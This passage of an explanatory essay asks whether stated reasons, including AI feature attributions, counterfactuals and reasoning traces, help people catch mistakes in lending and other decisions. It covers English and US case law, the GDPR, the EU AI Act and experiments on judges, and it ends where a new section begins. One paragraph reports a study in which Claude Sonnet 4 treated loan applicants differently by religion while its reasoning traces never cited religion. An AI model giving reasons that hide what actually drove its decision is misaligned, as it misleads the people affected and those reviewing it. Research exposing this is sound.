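# Whether AI Explanations Help Other People Catch AI Mistakes

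## Reasons, mistakes and the people who read them

AI systems decide, or help staff decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Lawmakers and developers increasingly ask for the grounds for these outputs. *Stated reasons* are the grounds given for an output, in any form and from any author, human or machine. They might be a letter from a bank, a ranking of factors or a few paragraphs from a language model. People want stated reasons for several purposes, including respect for the person affected. One of the most practical is catching mistakes. The person affected, or someone outside the organisation, reads the reasons, notices a mistake and presses for a correction. Critics fear that a fluent account mainly makes a wrong output look right.

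### One refusal, explained five ways

Take an invented applicant, Denise Hart, a hospital porter who asks her bank for £9,000 to replace her car. The bank holds four facts about her: an average income of £2,000 a month, £550 a month in repayments on other debts, 20 months in her current job, and one missed payment in the past two years. Its scoring model turns these into points:

score = 500 + (0.1 × income) − (0.2 × repayments) + (months in job) − (40 × missed payments)

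For Denise that comes to 500 + 200 − 110 + 20 − 40 = 570. The bank lends at 600 and above, so it refuses her. Denise is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. Machine-learning models can use far more facts and combine them in ways too complex to write on one line, but the bank's options for explaining its decision stay much the same.

The lender could tell Denise only that she scored 570 and needed at least 600. That would be accurate, but she could do almost nothing with it. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains that US credit rules don't accept a score alone and require specific reasons. Most US lenders choose these from a list of stock phrases such as "length of employment".

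A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to the output, compared with a reference point. For Denise, that is often the average applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns £2,600, repays £400, has been in the job for 40 months and has a quarter of a missed payment, which gives a score of 710. Denise scores 140 points less. Her income accounts for 60 of those points, her repayments for 30, the missed payment for 30 and her time in the job for 20. A different reference point would give different shares. These shares can be calculated exactly, but for models too complex to read, engineers estimate them, for instance with LIME, a tool that Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, describes as building a simpler model around the complicated one.

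A *counterfactual* names a change that would have reversed the decision: "With £300 more a month you would have been accepted." In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue for giving people statements like this. They define a counterfactual as a change to some inputs, with all the others held constant, that changes the score. Ideally, the change to the inputs is as small as possible. Anyone with access to the system can test the claim by changing the input and running the system again, which *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) cites as an advantage of the method.

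Several counterfactuals can fit the same refusal. Cutting Denise's repayments by £150 would also bring her to 600, and so would another 30 months in the job. Without the missed payment, she would have 610. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), objects that a borrower needs the change she would find easiest, and a bank can only guess which one that is.

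The bank could also send a written rationale: "Your existing commitments are high for your income, and your recent payment history raises concerns about affordability." An employee or a language model might write this. Either way, it is an *after-the-fact explanation*, produced to account for an output that already exists. Attributions and counterfactuals usually come after the fact too.

Finally, suppose the bank drops its formula and gives the file to a language model. Many of these models produce a *reasoning trace*, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. The trace for Denise's file might read: "Repayments are 550 against an income of 2,000, so debt already takes more than 30 per cent of income, which is over the bank's limit. There is also a missed payment. Decline." Because the trace comes before the decision, a reader could easily take it as a record of how the model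 reached that decision.

### What caused the refusal, and what would make it right

"The missed payment cost you 40 points" is an explanation because it tells Denise what caused the output. A justification would have to show that the refusal was right, which means showing that she did miss a payment and that one missed payment predicts default well enough to warrant deducting 40 points from anyone. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports the distinction as one between how the system arrived at its prediction and why anyone should believe it. Lawyers ask for more than a reason to believe the prediction, and in *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) a justification sets out why a decision is the right and just one, with an explanation as only a part of that.

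An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made without justifying it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual describes what the system treats as true, which may be false. Their example is someone who trusts a person more for being a Capricorn. A lender that scored people this way could accurately tell an applicant that a different star sign would have got them the loan. A bank can also find a respectable justification for a refusal that had a different cause. Górski compares this with a court, where people expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not a record of firing neurons. In Górski's view, a bank that sends its customers attribution weights is giving them the equivalent of that record.

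According to Selbst and Barocas, readers mostly rely on intuition to get from a model's reasons to its mistakes. They describe a medical model that had learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Anyone who knew a little medicine could see that this was wrong. Asthma patients in the data had done better because they came to hospital sooner and got more intensive care. But intuition helps little when a relationship is merely strange. The same article discusses a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. Knowing that a model uses this factor is not enough to judge whether it is a sound basis for hiring.

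An applicant may want a letter to cover more than cause and merit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) adds how to seek correction or review, who approved the decision, and who supervises it.

### Four kinds of mistake

**A wrong input.** The missed payment belongs to another D. Hart, who used to rent the same flat. With the record corrected, Denise scores 610 and gets her loan. She would spot the error immediately if the letter included the payment. The attribution includes it, but the counterfactual about income doesn't, and might lead her to look for extra shifts to make up for a database error. Refusal letters are better at exposing wrong data than any other kind of mistake. Selbst and Barocas observe that Wachter and colleagues give only one example of how a counterfactual could help someone contest a decision, and it depends on data being inaccurate or missing.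 Selbst and Barocas add that a person would probably need to know the system's logic to contest its inferences.

**A wrong rule.** Now suppose that the payment was hers. The bank averages income over the past twelve months. Denise earned £1,600 a month part-time for the first six and has earned £2,400 a month since, so her average is £2,000, but she will be repaying the loan out of £2,400. On her current pay she would score 610. Every figure on file is correct, but the rule understates the income of everyone whose pay has recently gone up.

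The Australian government made a mistake of this type on a large scale. *The Right to Explanation*, a philosophical defence of such a right, describes how an algorithm spread each welfare claimant's yearly income evenly across fortnights, so seasonal workers got notices for debts they did not owe. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without learning the details of their own files.

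Whether Denise could spot the mistake from her letter depends on the wording. "£300 more a month" would not reveal it, but "£2,300 instead of £2,000" would alert her to a problem, because she already earns more than £2,300. Even then, she could not tell whether the bank had an averaging rule or had copied down the wrong number.

**A bad inference from right inputs.** The reasoning trace above uses the right facts and the right limit, but the step between them is wrong. £550 out of £2,000 is 27.5 per cent, which is under the 30 per cent limit. Denise can find this error only if the bank shows her that step with its numbers and she does the division. The word "high" in the written rationale would hide it. Some bad inferences involve no faulty arithmetic. If Denise missed the payment in the week when the hospital's payroll system failed, it would be unfair to treat that as a sign of carelessness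 with money, and she is best placed to know it.

**A pattern of unfairness across many cases.** No version of Denise's letter could reveal this one. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), alleged that the lender Earnest had fed its model the average loan default rate of each applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to lose out. A letter citing the college's default rate could have been accurate in every word and still have given a single applicant no sign of the disparity. (The office also alleged that the company's refusal notices were inaccurate.)

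Language models can produce patterns that are even harder to see. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave several models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one attribute. One pair differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, approved one version and rejected the other, and neither reasoning trace cited religion as a factor. The model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one trace and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Either trace looks like ordinary underwriting when read alone, but across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants with a minority religion.

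### Who reads the reasons

The bank's loan officer may see the output before Denise does. As the professional using the system, the officer has the file open, knows the trade and may have the power to overrule the system. After a few hundred applications, the officer also has some sense of where it goes wrong. But the officer knows nothing about Denise beyond the file, so the other D. Hart's missed payment looks like hers. Professionals also know what an official phrase means in practice. According to an Indiana state senator quoted in *The Right to Explanation*, welfare claimants refused for "failure to cooperate" could once call a caseworker and learn which document or signature was missing, but they had nobody to call after a pilot scheme automated eligibility.

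Denise knows her own pay, her own debts and the week of the payroll failure. She knows only what the bank tells her about its rules, and nothing about other applicants. According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), European data protection law may entitle people in her position to learn which factors contributed to a decision, but not how the system calculates the result. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, thinks that counterfactuals in particular leave such readers dependent, because people can choose whether to act on the advice but cannot scrutinise it, and so take it on authority.

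An *outside reviewer*, such as a court, auditor, regulator, researcher or journalist, can examine a decision but neither made it nor is its subject. Outside reviewers have the advantage of being able to compare cases. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez et al., 2017) lists questions that a useful explanation might answer, including why two similar-looking cases got different decisions. Denise can't ask that question because she has seen only one case, but a regulator with ten thousand files can, and may also know which differences the law forbids as grounds for a decision. But the regulator usually arrives long after the refusal and doesn't know that Denise's hours went up in the summer.

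These readers need different texts. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) counts the data science team as a further audience and says that the field of explainable AI developed mainly to serve it. Many of the available tools therefore suit someone debugging a model.

### The argument for giving reasons, and the rival claim

Suppose again that the missed payment was never Denise's. For the stated reasons to get her the loan, four things have to go right.

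1. The reasons are *faithful*: they match what actually produced the output. If the bank blames the missed payment and the score really turned on her postcode, clearing her record changes nothing.
2. The reasons are *checkable*: Denise can test them against facts, documents or rules available to her, at a cost she can bear. She can compare "one missed payment, on 4 March" with her bank statements. "Your payment history raises concerns" gives her nothing to look up.
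3. Readers tell good reasons from bad. They reject a larger share of wrong outputs (the *error detection rate*) without rejecting just as many more of the correct ones (the *false alarm rate*).
4. A challenge leads to correction. This is *contestability*, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have the organisation reconsider and correct it. As *The Right to Explanation* puts the point, an explanation of refused benefits cannot overturn the refusal without an appeals process, and an appeals process does little for people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

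A mistake is corrected only if all four steps succeed, so the losses multiply. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each step succeeds seven times in ten when the earlier ones have. Then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent, of mistakes would be corrected. If the bank ignores complaints, no mistakes are corrected, however good the first three steps are. The rates would also differ by reader and by mistake, since Denise may be very good at catching a false record and very bad at catching a pattern.

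The rival claim is that people are more likely to accept an AI output when it comes with reasons, whether or not it is right. Denise reads "concerns about affordability", thinks it sounds like something a careful bank would worry about, and drops the matter. The loan officer reads "more than 30 per cent", recognises the limit and moves on to the next file. Accepting a wrong AI output is called *over-reliance*, and on this view stated reasons are one of its causes.

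Both claims allow that people will accept more correct outputs when given reasons. They differ on wrong outputs. The four-step argument holds only if people accept fewer of these, while the rival claim predicts that they will accept more. Recent studies offer some support for each. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), who was judging claims with an AI system's help, said: "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*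 (2026) concluded that users had treated the explanation as a "reassurance cue" rather than as evidence to weigh, although they accepted the system's advice no more often with explanations than without.

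## The legal duty to give reasons

Long before banks automated their lending, courts hearing cases about ministers, tribunals and councils debated the purpose of giving reasons. The House of Lords' decision in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993) contains the fullest version of the argument that reasons expose mistakes. Four men serving life sentences for murder brought the case against the British government.

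### Doody and the unexplained number

A judge in an English murder case had to pass a life sentence, but most murderers eventually left prison. The Home Secretary, a government minister, fixed the number of years each had to serve as punishment. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice sent him confidential recommendations, which he considered but did not have to follow. The prisoner learned only the date of his first Parole Board review. From that date, Stephen Doody could work out that he had to serve 15 years. Three other prisoners had terms of 12, 11 and no more than 20 years, and none of the four knew the reasons for his term.

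Lord Mustill, whose speech the other judges adopted, gave two explanations for why the prisoners wanted to know. They had the ordinary human wish to hear the reason for such a weighty decision. They also hoped to point out "errors of fact or reasoning" and so change the minister's mind, or else challenge him in court. The government replied that a prisoner already knows the circumstances of his crime and can deduce the rest. Lord Mustill rejected this because a prisoner knew what evidence the court had heard, but not what the judge and the minister had made of it, or whether the minister had seen anything else. The minister's number often differed from the judges', so the answer could hardly be obvious.

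Lord Mustill dealt separately with what a prisoner should be told before the decision and after it. Before the decision, the prisoner could send the minister written arguments, but these were of little use unless he knew what he had to answer. He was therefore entitled to the gist of the judges' recommendation, including their reasons. Otherwise he might fail to answer "some supposed fact which he could controvert", an opinion he could challenge, or a policy he could argue against. In Denise's case, the supposed fact is the other D. Hart's missed payment, and the policy is the bank's habit of averaging pay over a year. The bank does not tell her about either before it decides, so she can respond only after it has refused her.

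Lord Mustill's case for giving reasons after the decision rested partly on fairness. Every other prisoner heard reasons for his sentence, while the murderer was given a date without explanation: "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." He also argued that although the prisoner could ask a court to review the minister's decision, he had almost no way to tell whether it was mistaken if he knew only the facts of the crime and a number of years. Lord Mustill wanted prisoners to be able to spot "the kind of error which would entitle the court to intervene", and he concluded that they could do so only if the minister disclosed his reasoning.

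Lord Mustill had a narrow kind of error in mind. A court reviewing a minister's decision does not decide the matter afresh. He warned prisoners that they would not win by showing that the minister had disagreed with the judges. They would have to show a fault in how the minister reached the decision. He also declined to predict whether one of the four, Kenneth Pegg, would find anything to complain about once he saw the reasons. *Doody* therefore supports the claim that people can't find certain mistakes without reasons, but it contains no evidence on how often they find those mistakes when they are given reasons.

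The order was also narrower than the argument, since it required the Home Secretary to give reasons only for departing from the judges' recommended period. Lord Mustill accepted that English law imposed no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions.

The same problem now arises in automated decisions. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, discusses a hypothetical restaurant owner, modelled on a real Dutch case, who applies for pandemic aid through an online platform. A page tells her she is ineligible and does not let her correct or resubmit the form. Officials confirm that the page was the decision. Conticelli points out that nobody will ever know whether she lost the money because of her own clerical error.

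### How much the reasons must contain

In *Regina v Civil Service Appeal Board, Ex parte Cunningham*, two years before Doody, the Court of Appeal considered a board that had awarded an unfairly dismissed prison officer less than half of what an industrial tribunal would probably have given him. The board refused to explain the figure. The officer had no right of appeal, and the court counted this in favour of requiring reasons. Lord Donaldson also distinguished the duty to give reasons to the person affected from the duty to give them to the court. A court can strike down a decision solely because a public body failed to give the person reasons it owed them. If the body fails to give reasons to the court during a legal challenge, the judges may draw unfavourable conclusions, but need not.

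A body can give reasons and still explain almost nothing. In *Save Britain's Heritage v Number 1 Poultry Ltd*, a 1991 case about demolishing listed buildings in the City of London, Lord Bridge examined an older test that reasons must be "proper, intelligible and adequate". Improper reasons reveal a flaw that a court can act on, and unintelligible reasons amount to no reasons. Adequacy is harder to judge, and Lord Bridge declined to set a general standard for it. How specific the reasons must be depends on what was in dispute.

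In the lower court, Lord Justice Woolf had taken the stricter view that a court should presume inadequate reasons had harmed the challenger, unless the gap could not be hiding a flaw. Lord Bridge put the burden on the challenger instead. Where a decision turned on a disputed fact, it may be enough that the reasons do not show how the official resolved it. Where the decision was mainly a matter of judgement, the challenger must raise a substantial doubt about whether the official decided on proper grounds. This burden is a problem for finding errors, because the vagueness of a passage makes it difficult for a challenger to show that it may conceal a mistake.

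Some stock phrases fail even this test. *The age of reasons* (Dobson, 2007) describes a minister who reduced the punishments of firefighters whose employer had dismissed them for using their positions for private gain. The minister wrote that dismissal was too harsh "in the interests of justice". The judge called the phrase "wholly uninformative" because the reduced penalty already showed that the minister thought dismissal too harsh. The phrase "concerns about affordability" gives Denise about as little information.

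### Reasons that arrive late

The minister in the firefighters' case later supplied fuller reasons, but the judge refused to rely on them. They came a year after the decisions and after the employer had set out its challenge, and no record from the meeting supported them. The judge could not be confident that they were the minister's reasons at the time, though he did not doubt the honesty of the person who wrote them.

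Ermakov, a 1995 Court of Appeal decision, is the leading English case on late reasons. A council refused to house a homeless family, and when the family went to court, the housing officer gave a different reason from the one in the council's letter. The court rejected the new reason. According to Dobson, judges following Ermakov and related cases ask whether the new reasons fit the original ones, whether the whole committee shared them, how long they took to appear, and whether someone may have composed them to defend a decision already made. If a statute requires reasons as part of the decision notice, a court will accept later evidence only in exceptional cases, if at all. Judges more readily accept reasons given in correspondence than reasons given after a lawsuit begins.

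American courts similarly judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it made the decision. In SEC v. Chenery (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting fully from shares they bought while the company was reorganising. The Supreme Court found that the legal principles the commission relied on did not go as far as it believed, and refused to uphold the order on other grounds that the commission's lawyers offered in court. The commission then reconsidered the case and reached the same result for reasons drawn from its own experience, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. Even convincing the Supreme Court that an agency's reasons are wrong may therefore not change the final outcome.

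In Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), the US Supreme Court found a gap in an agency's reasoning by reading its written reasons. The American road safety agency had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. Manufacturers planned to fit mostly belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. The Court noticed that this was an objection to detachable belts and did not explain why the agency had not simply required airbags, an option its statement never discussed. The judges could see this without special access to the agency's thinking because the statement set out the steps and they knew enough about the alternatives to notice that one was missing.

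A plausible reason can pass that kind of reading and still be false. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the US government said it was adding a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights law. The Supreme Court concluded that this explanation was contrived. Nothing in the explanation's text revealed this, but internal records showed that the Commerce Department had wanted the question first and then looked for another department to request it.

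These cases are relevant to AI explanations because most of those are also produced after the decision. Courts distrust late reasons from officials because memory fades and people defend themselves. Neither problem affects Denise's scoring formula. If the bank keeps the formula and her file, it can recalculate her 570 points a year later and find that each input contributed the same amount. A written rationale that an employee or a language model composes after she complains is much closer to what the judges in Ermakov refused to accept. It may be correct, but there is reason for caution because it was written late, to justify a decision already made.

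### What else reasons are for

The duty to give reasons has always had purposes besides catching mistakes. In a 1993 case about university research funding, which Dobson quotes, Mr Justice Sedley listed several benefits. Giving reasons may focus the decision-maker on the right questions, show the recipient that this has happened, and show how the result was reached. Last, as an alternative, he said that reasons may alert the recipient to a legal flaw. He also listed drawbacks, including the burden on officials, a false appearance of unanimity in a divided committee, and the demand that people explain value judgements they can't always put into words. He decided that fairness did not require reasons in that case.

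Courts assert most confidently that giving reasons disciplines the judge. In Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies (1999), the Court of Appeal said that a judge who must explain a decision is much more likely to base it soundly on the evidence. Researchers have since tested this psychological claim in experiments on judges. The court also based the duty on respect for the parties, since fairness requires that they know why they won or lost. In the planning cases, Lord Bridge expected reasons to help a refused developer judge whether a different scheme would succeed, and to help objectors see how a decision might affect future applications. Lord Mustill and Dobson connect reasons with openness in government, and so with public confidence in it.

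A duty can serve all of these purposes and still catch few errors. Suppose Denise's bank sends a letter that explains the refusal and advises her to apply again when she earns £300 more a month. The bank has treated her politely and she knows what to aim for, and a compliance officer may have thought harder about the lending policy because someone had to write the letter, but the other D. Hart's missed payment is still on her file.

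### European rules on automated decisions

The English cases above bind public bodies, but Denise's bank is a private company. For companies, the main European source of a duty to give reasons is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such decisions where a contract requires it or the person explicitly consents, but must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under Article 15, the person can request "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only the preamble uses the word "explanation" in this context, and lawyers argued for years over whether the regulation created a right to one.

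The Court of Justice of the European Union considered the duty to give reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

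An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not told CK enough. The firm sent her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the firm had done its duty. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert listed the minimum she should receive: the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to disclose a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether it had used the formula it described.

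The CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation", reasoning that people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand why it went against them. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, so that the person understands which of their data it used and how. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual.

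The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If Dun & Bradstreet used one assessment for the refusal and described another to CK, it has to explain the difference. The Vienna court had warned that a right to information would be worthless if people could not verify what they received, because companies could send them false explanations. The CJEU pointed out that people can already obtain their own data and check that it is correct. But it did not give CK the list of other people's scores that would have let her test the firm's description of its method. When a company objects that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The decision subject may therefore never see the evidence that could expose a false explanation, even if the regulator or court does.

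The ruling came more than five years after CK won her first final judgment. In March 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial services firms to alert it to the ruling.

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether it applies depends on who made the decision. A credit agency can say that it only calculates a score, and the bank can say that a member of staff made the choice. The case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* describes such a dispute over SCHUFA, a German agency that produced credit scores but did not grant or refuse loans. In 2023 the CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But if Denise's loan officer really weighs up each case, the bank can argue that Article 22 does not apply.

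The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, would partly close that gap. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone significantly affected by the decision who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* lists recruitment and credit scoring among the high-risk uses. Article 86 does not specify how specific the explanation must be. It also has no equivalent of the CJEU's "actually applied", although a false account would hardly be clear and meaningful.

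Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but on a literal reading a bank that keeps its present scoring model could avoid it for years. That date is the Act's general start date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amending law of July 2026, known as the AI Omnibus, left it in place. The omnibus did not amend Article 86 either. But it postponed the main rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. It also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start, unless someone significantly changes their design after that. The exemption does not cover systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

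### Refusal notices in the United States, and two newer rules

Applicants refused credit by American lenders have had a right to the reasons since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. The Senate committee behind the requirement expected it to educate borrowers and give them a chance to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information. The lender must normally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

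The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The official commentary on Regulation B requires them to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender must include a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant. If the age of her car counted against her, for example, the notice must list that. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

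The commentary allows lenders that use scoring systems to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who only just passed. Compared with the average applicant, Denise lost the most points for income and some for each of the other three factors. Now suppose that, on average, people who just passed earn £2,100 a month, repay £550, have been in their jobs for 20 months and have 0.25 missed payments, which gives a score of 610. Compared with them, Denise lost 30 points for the missed payment, 10 for income and none for the other two factors. An accurate notice could therefore list four reasons with income first, or two with the missed payment first, depending on which comparison the lender used.

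The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 telling lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse a vague notice, and that they should not pick a stock phrase that failed to reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the requirement to give specific and accurate reasons does not depend on the circulars. It comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret. The requirement does not guarantee enforcement, but state authorities can also act, as Massachusetts did when it alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate.

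California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses using automated technology for significant decisions must follow from 1 January 2027. A consumer will be able to ask how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and how the business used that output. Businesses may withhold trade secrets, and the rules don't require them to give those secrets to a court or regulator, whereas the CJEU does. California's privacy law also exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules will probably help job applicants more than borrowers.

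Britain, where Denise lives, kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to automate significant decisions, but requires them to give people information about such decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest the result. These provisions took effect in February 2026. They apply only where a decision had no meaningful human involvement, and they do not specify how detailed the information must be. British courts may take account of the CJEU's 2025 ruling but do not have to follow it. The Consumer Credit Act has an older, more concrete rule that a lender who refuses someone because of information from a credit reference agency must tell that person so and identify the agency.

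### What Denise could find out

The table shows what Denise would get under each set of legal rules if she applied for the same loan in different places and the bank's system made the decision alone. It covers the two mistakes in her example that concern the bank's records and rules.

| Rules | What she could obtain | Someone else's missed payment | Averaging a year's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with a bank in Vienna | A copy of her data and a plain account of the method actually applied | She would see it in her data, though a counterfactual about income could omit it | She would see it if the bank's account of its method mentioned averaging |
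| AI Act, Article 86, once it covers her bank's system | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | She would see it if the bank treated it as a main element | She would probably not see it |
| US refusal notice | The principal reasons, usually no more than four | She would see a general phrase about past payment problems, with no date or lender | She would see only that her income was too low |
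| UK rules | Information about the decision, a copy of her data on request, and the name of any credit agency behind the refusal | She would see it in her data or her credit file | It would depend on how much the bank chose to disclose |

In most of these places, the applicant would catch the false record by reading her data, and the explanation would mainly give her a reason to look. The American notice works this way too. When a lender relies on a credit report, federal law entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. If the notice gave "past payment problems" as the reason, a woman who has never missed a payment would be surprised, and the report would show her which debt to dispute.

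The rules help much less with a bad inference. Suppose the language model decides her case and wrongly concludes that £550 is more than 30 per cent of £2,000. An American lender could send the stock reason "excessive obligations in relation to income". That would accurately report the model's reason for refusing her, but it would give her no reason to check the arithmetic. A European bank would have to describe the procedure it actually applied. If it disclosed the 30 per cent limit, she could check the arithmetic herself. But the CJEU does not require a description of every step, and the bank might leave out the faulty one. None of these rules gives her a comparison with other applicants, so she would not be able to see an unfair pattern.

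### Should AI have to explain more than people do?

Some administrative lawyers think that calls for AI explanations already go too far. People often give incomplete reasons, and the law accepts them. In Flannery, the Court of Appeal said that where a case depends on which of two witnesses is telling the truth, a judge may need to say little more than that he believes one of them. Doody entitled prisoners to the gist of the judges' advice. Nobody asks a caseworker to report her mood or her upbringing, although either might have affected her decision. On this view, a public body or bank that uses AI should state the facts, the rule and the connection between them, as a person would have to, and the inner workings of the software are irrelevant. A stricter standard could also deprive people of a system that is faster and more consistent than the officials it replaces.

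This argument is persuasive about what the letter should contain. Denise needs to know about the missed payment, the 30 per cent limit and the averaging rule, and a complete printout of a neural network would not give her any of these in a usable form. The CJEU rejected the complex formula as an explanation for much the same reason.

It is less persuasive about what evidence should support the letter. When courts accept an official's brief reasons, they rely on other evidence that the reasons are genuine, such as minutes, dates and the consistency of earlier letters. In the firefighters' case that evidence was missing, and the judge set aside a statement even though he did not question its honesty. A language model can write a letter that meets the human standard in form without any such evidence to support it. The scale of harm also differs, because a loan officer who misjudges Denise's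 recent pay rise harms the applicants she handles, while a scoring rule with the same fault harms everyone who applies to the bank after a pay rise.

A bank can also remove the missed payment, run its software again and see whether the score reaches 610. Nobody could test a Home Secretary's decision this way. The test takes very little effort, which is a good reason to ask for it even though the law never required anything similar of ministers.

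## Writing reasons as a discipline, and what changes when AI writes them

Having to write reasons might prevent mistakes before anyone reads the reasons, as the Court of Appeal expected in Flannery. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) quotes American judges on how this happens. A judge settles on a result, tries to justify it on paper, finds that the opinion "won't write", and changes the result.

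Denise's loan officer could have the same experience. Before writing that her debts are over the bank's limit, the officer would have to do the division, and would find that they aren't. But writing would not expose the other D. Hart's missed payment, because nothing in the file contradicts it. Writing down reasons should therefore help most with bad inferences and with prejudices that the writer would be embarrassed to put on paper.

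### Experiments on Chinese judges

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias*, Liu (2018) tested the idea on serving judges in China. The 2016 dissertation has an earlier version of the work, with detailed figures for the first two experiments. Liu recruited 145 judges attending training classes in Zhejiang province. They read about a case in which three men robbed a woman and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in her car and hit the motorcycle, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence or had gone too far and committed manslaughter.

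Half of the judges also read that she was a government official and that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which was irrelevant to self-defence, so a harsher sentence from these judges would be a sign of bias. Some judges decided straight away, while others first had to write their reasons or wait at least a minute.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe | Gap | Judges' confidence in their decision |
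|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years | 71.6% |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years | 64.4% |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years | 65.7% |

Writing first and pausing each cut the gap by about three quarters. These effects are large, but the groups were small, and the two that decided straight away had 24 and 27 judges. The reduction from writing was only marginally significant, and the reduction from the pause fell just short of marginal significance. The verdicts fit the theory less well than the sentences did. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 14.3 percentage points among judges who waited a minute, almost the same as the 15.2 points among those who decided straight away, though neither difference was statistically significant.

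Liu also tested whether writing made judges less responsive to any striking fact, relevant or not. He gave the same judges a theft case and told half of them that the thief had recently served a sentence for an earlier theft, for which Chinese law requires a longer sentence. Those judges added roughly a year under all three procedures, so the ones who wrote first still responded to a relevant fact.

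The result for the pause suggests that the benefit comes from thinking before committing to an answer, and that writing is one way to make people do that. Fear of an audience may matter less. In separate experiments in the dissertation, Liu told some judges that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions anonymously, and found no detectable effect. That test involved only about 50 judges, and a judge whose name is on a ruling may well feel more pressure.

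In the third experiment in the 2018 article, Liu found that delegating the writing of opinions, as many judges do to law clerks, reinforced judges' biases. One plausible explanation is that judges who delegate get back a finished argument for what they already believed, so they never discover when a decision can't be justified in writing.

### Fewer mistakes, or stricter rule-following?

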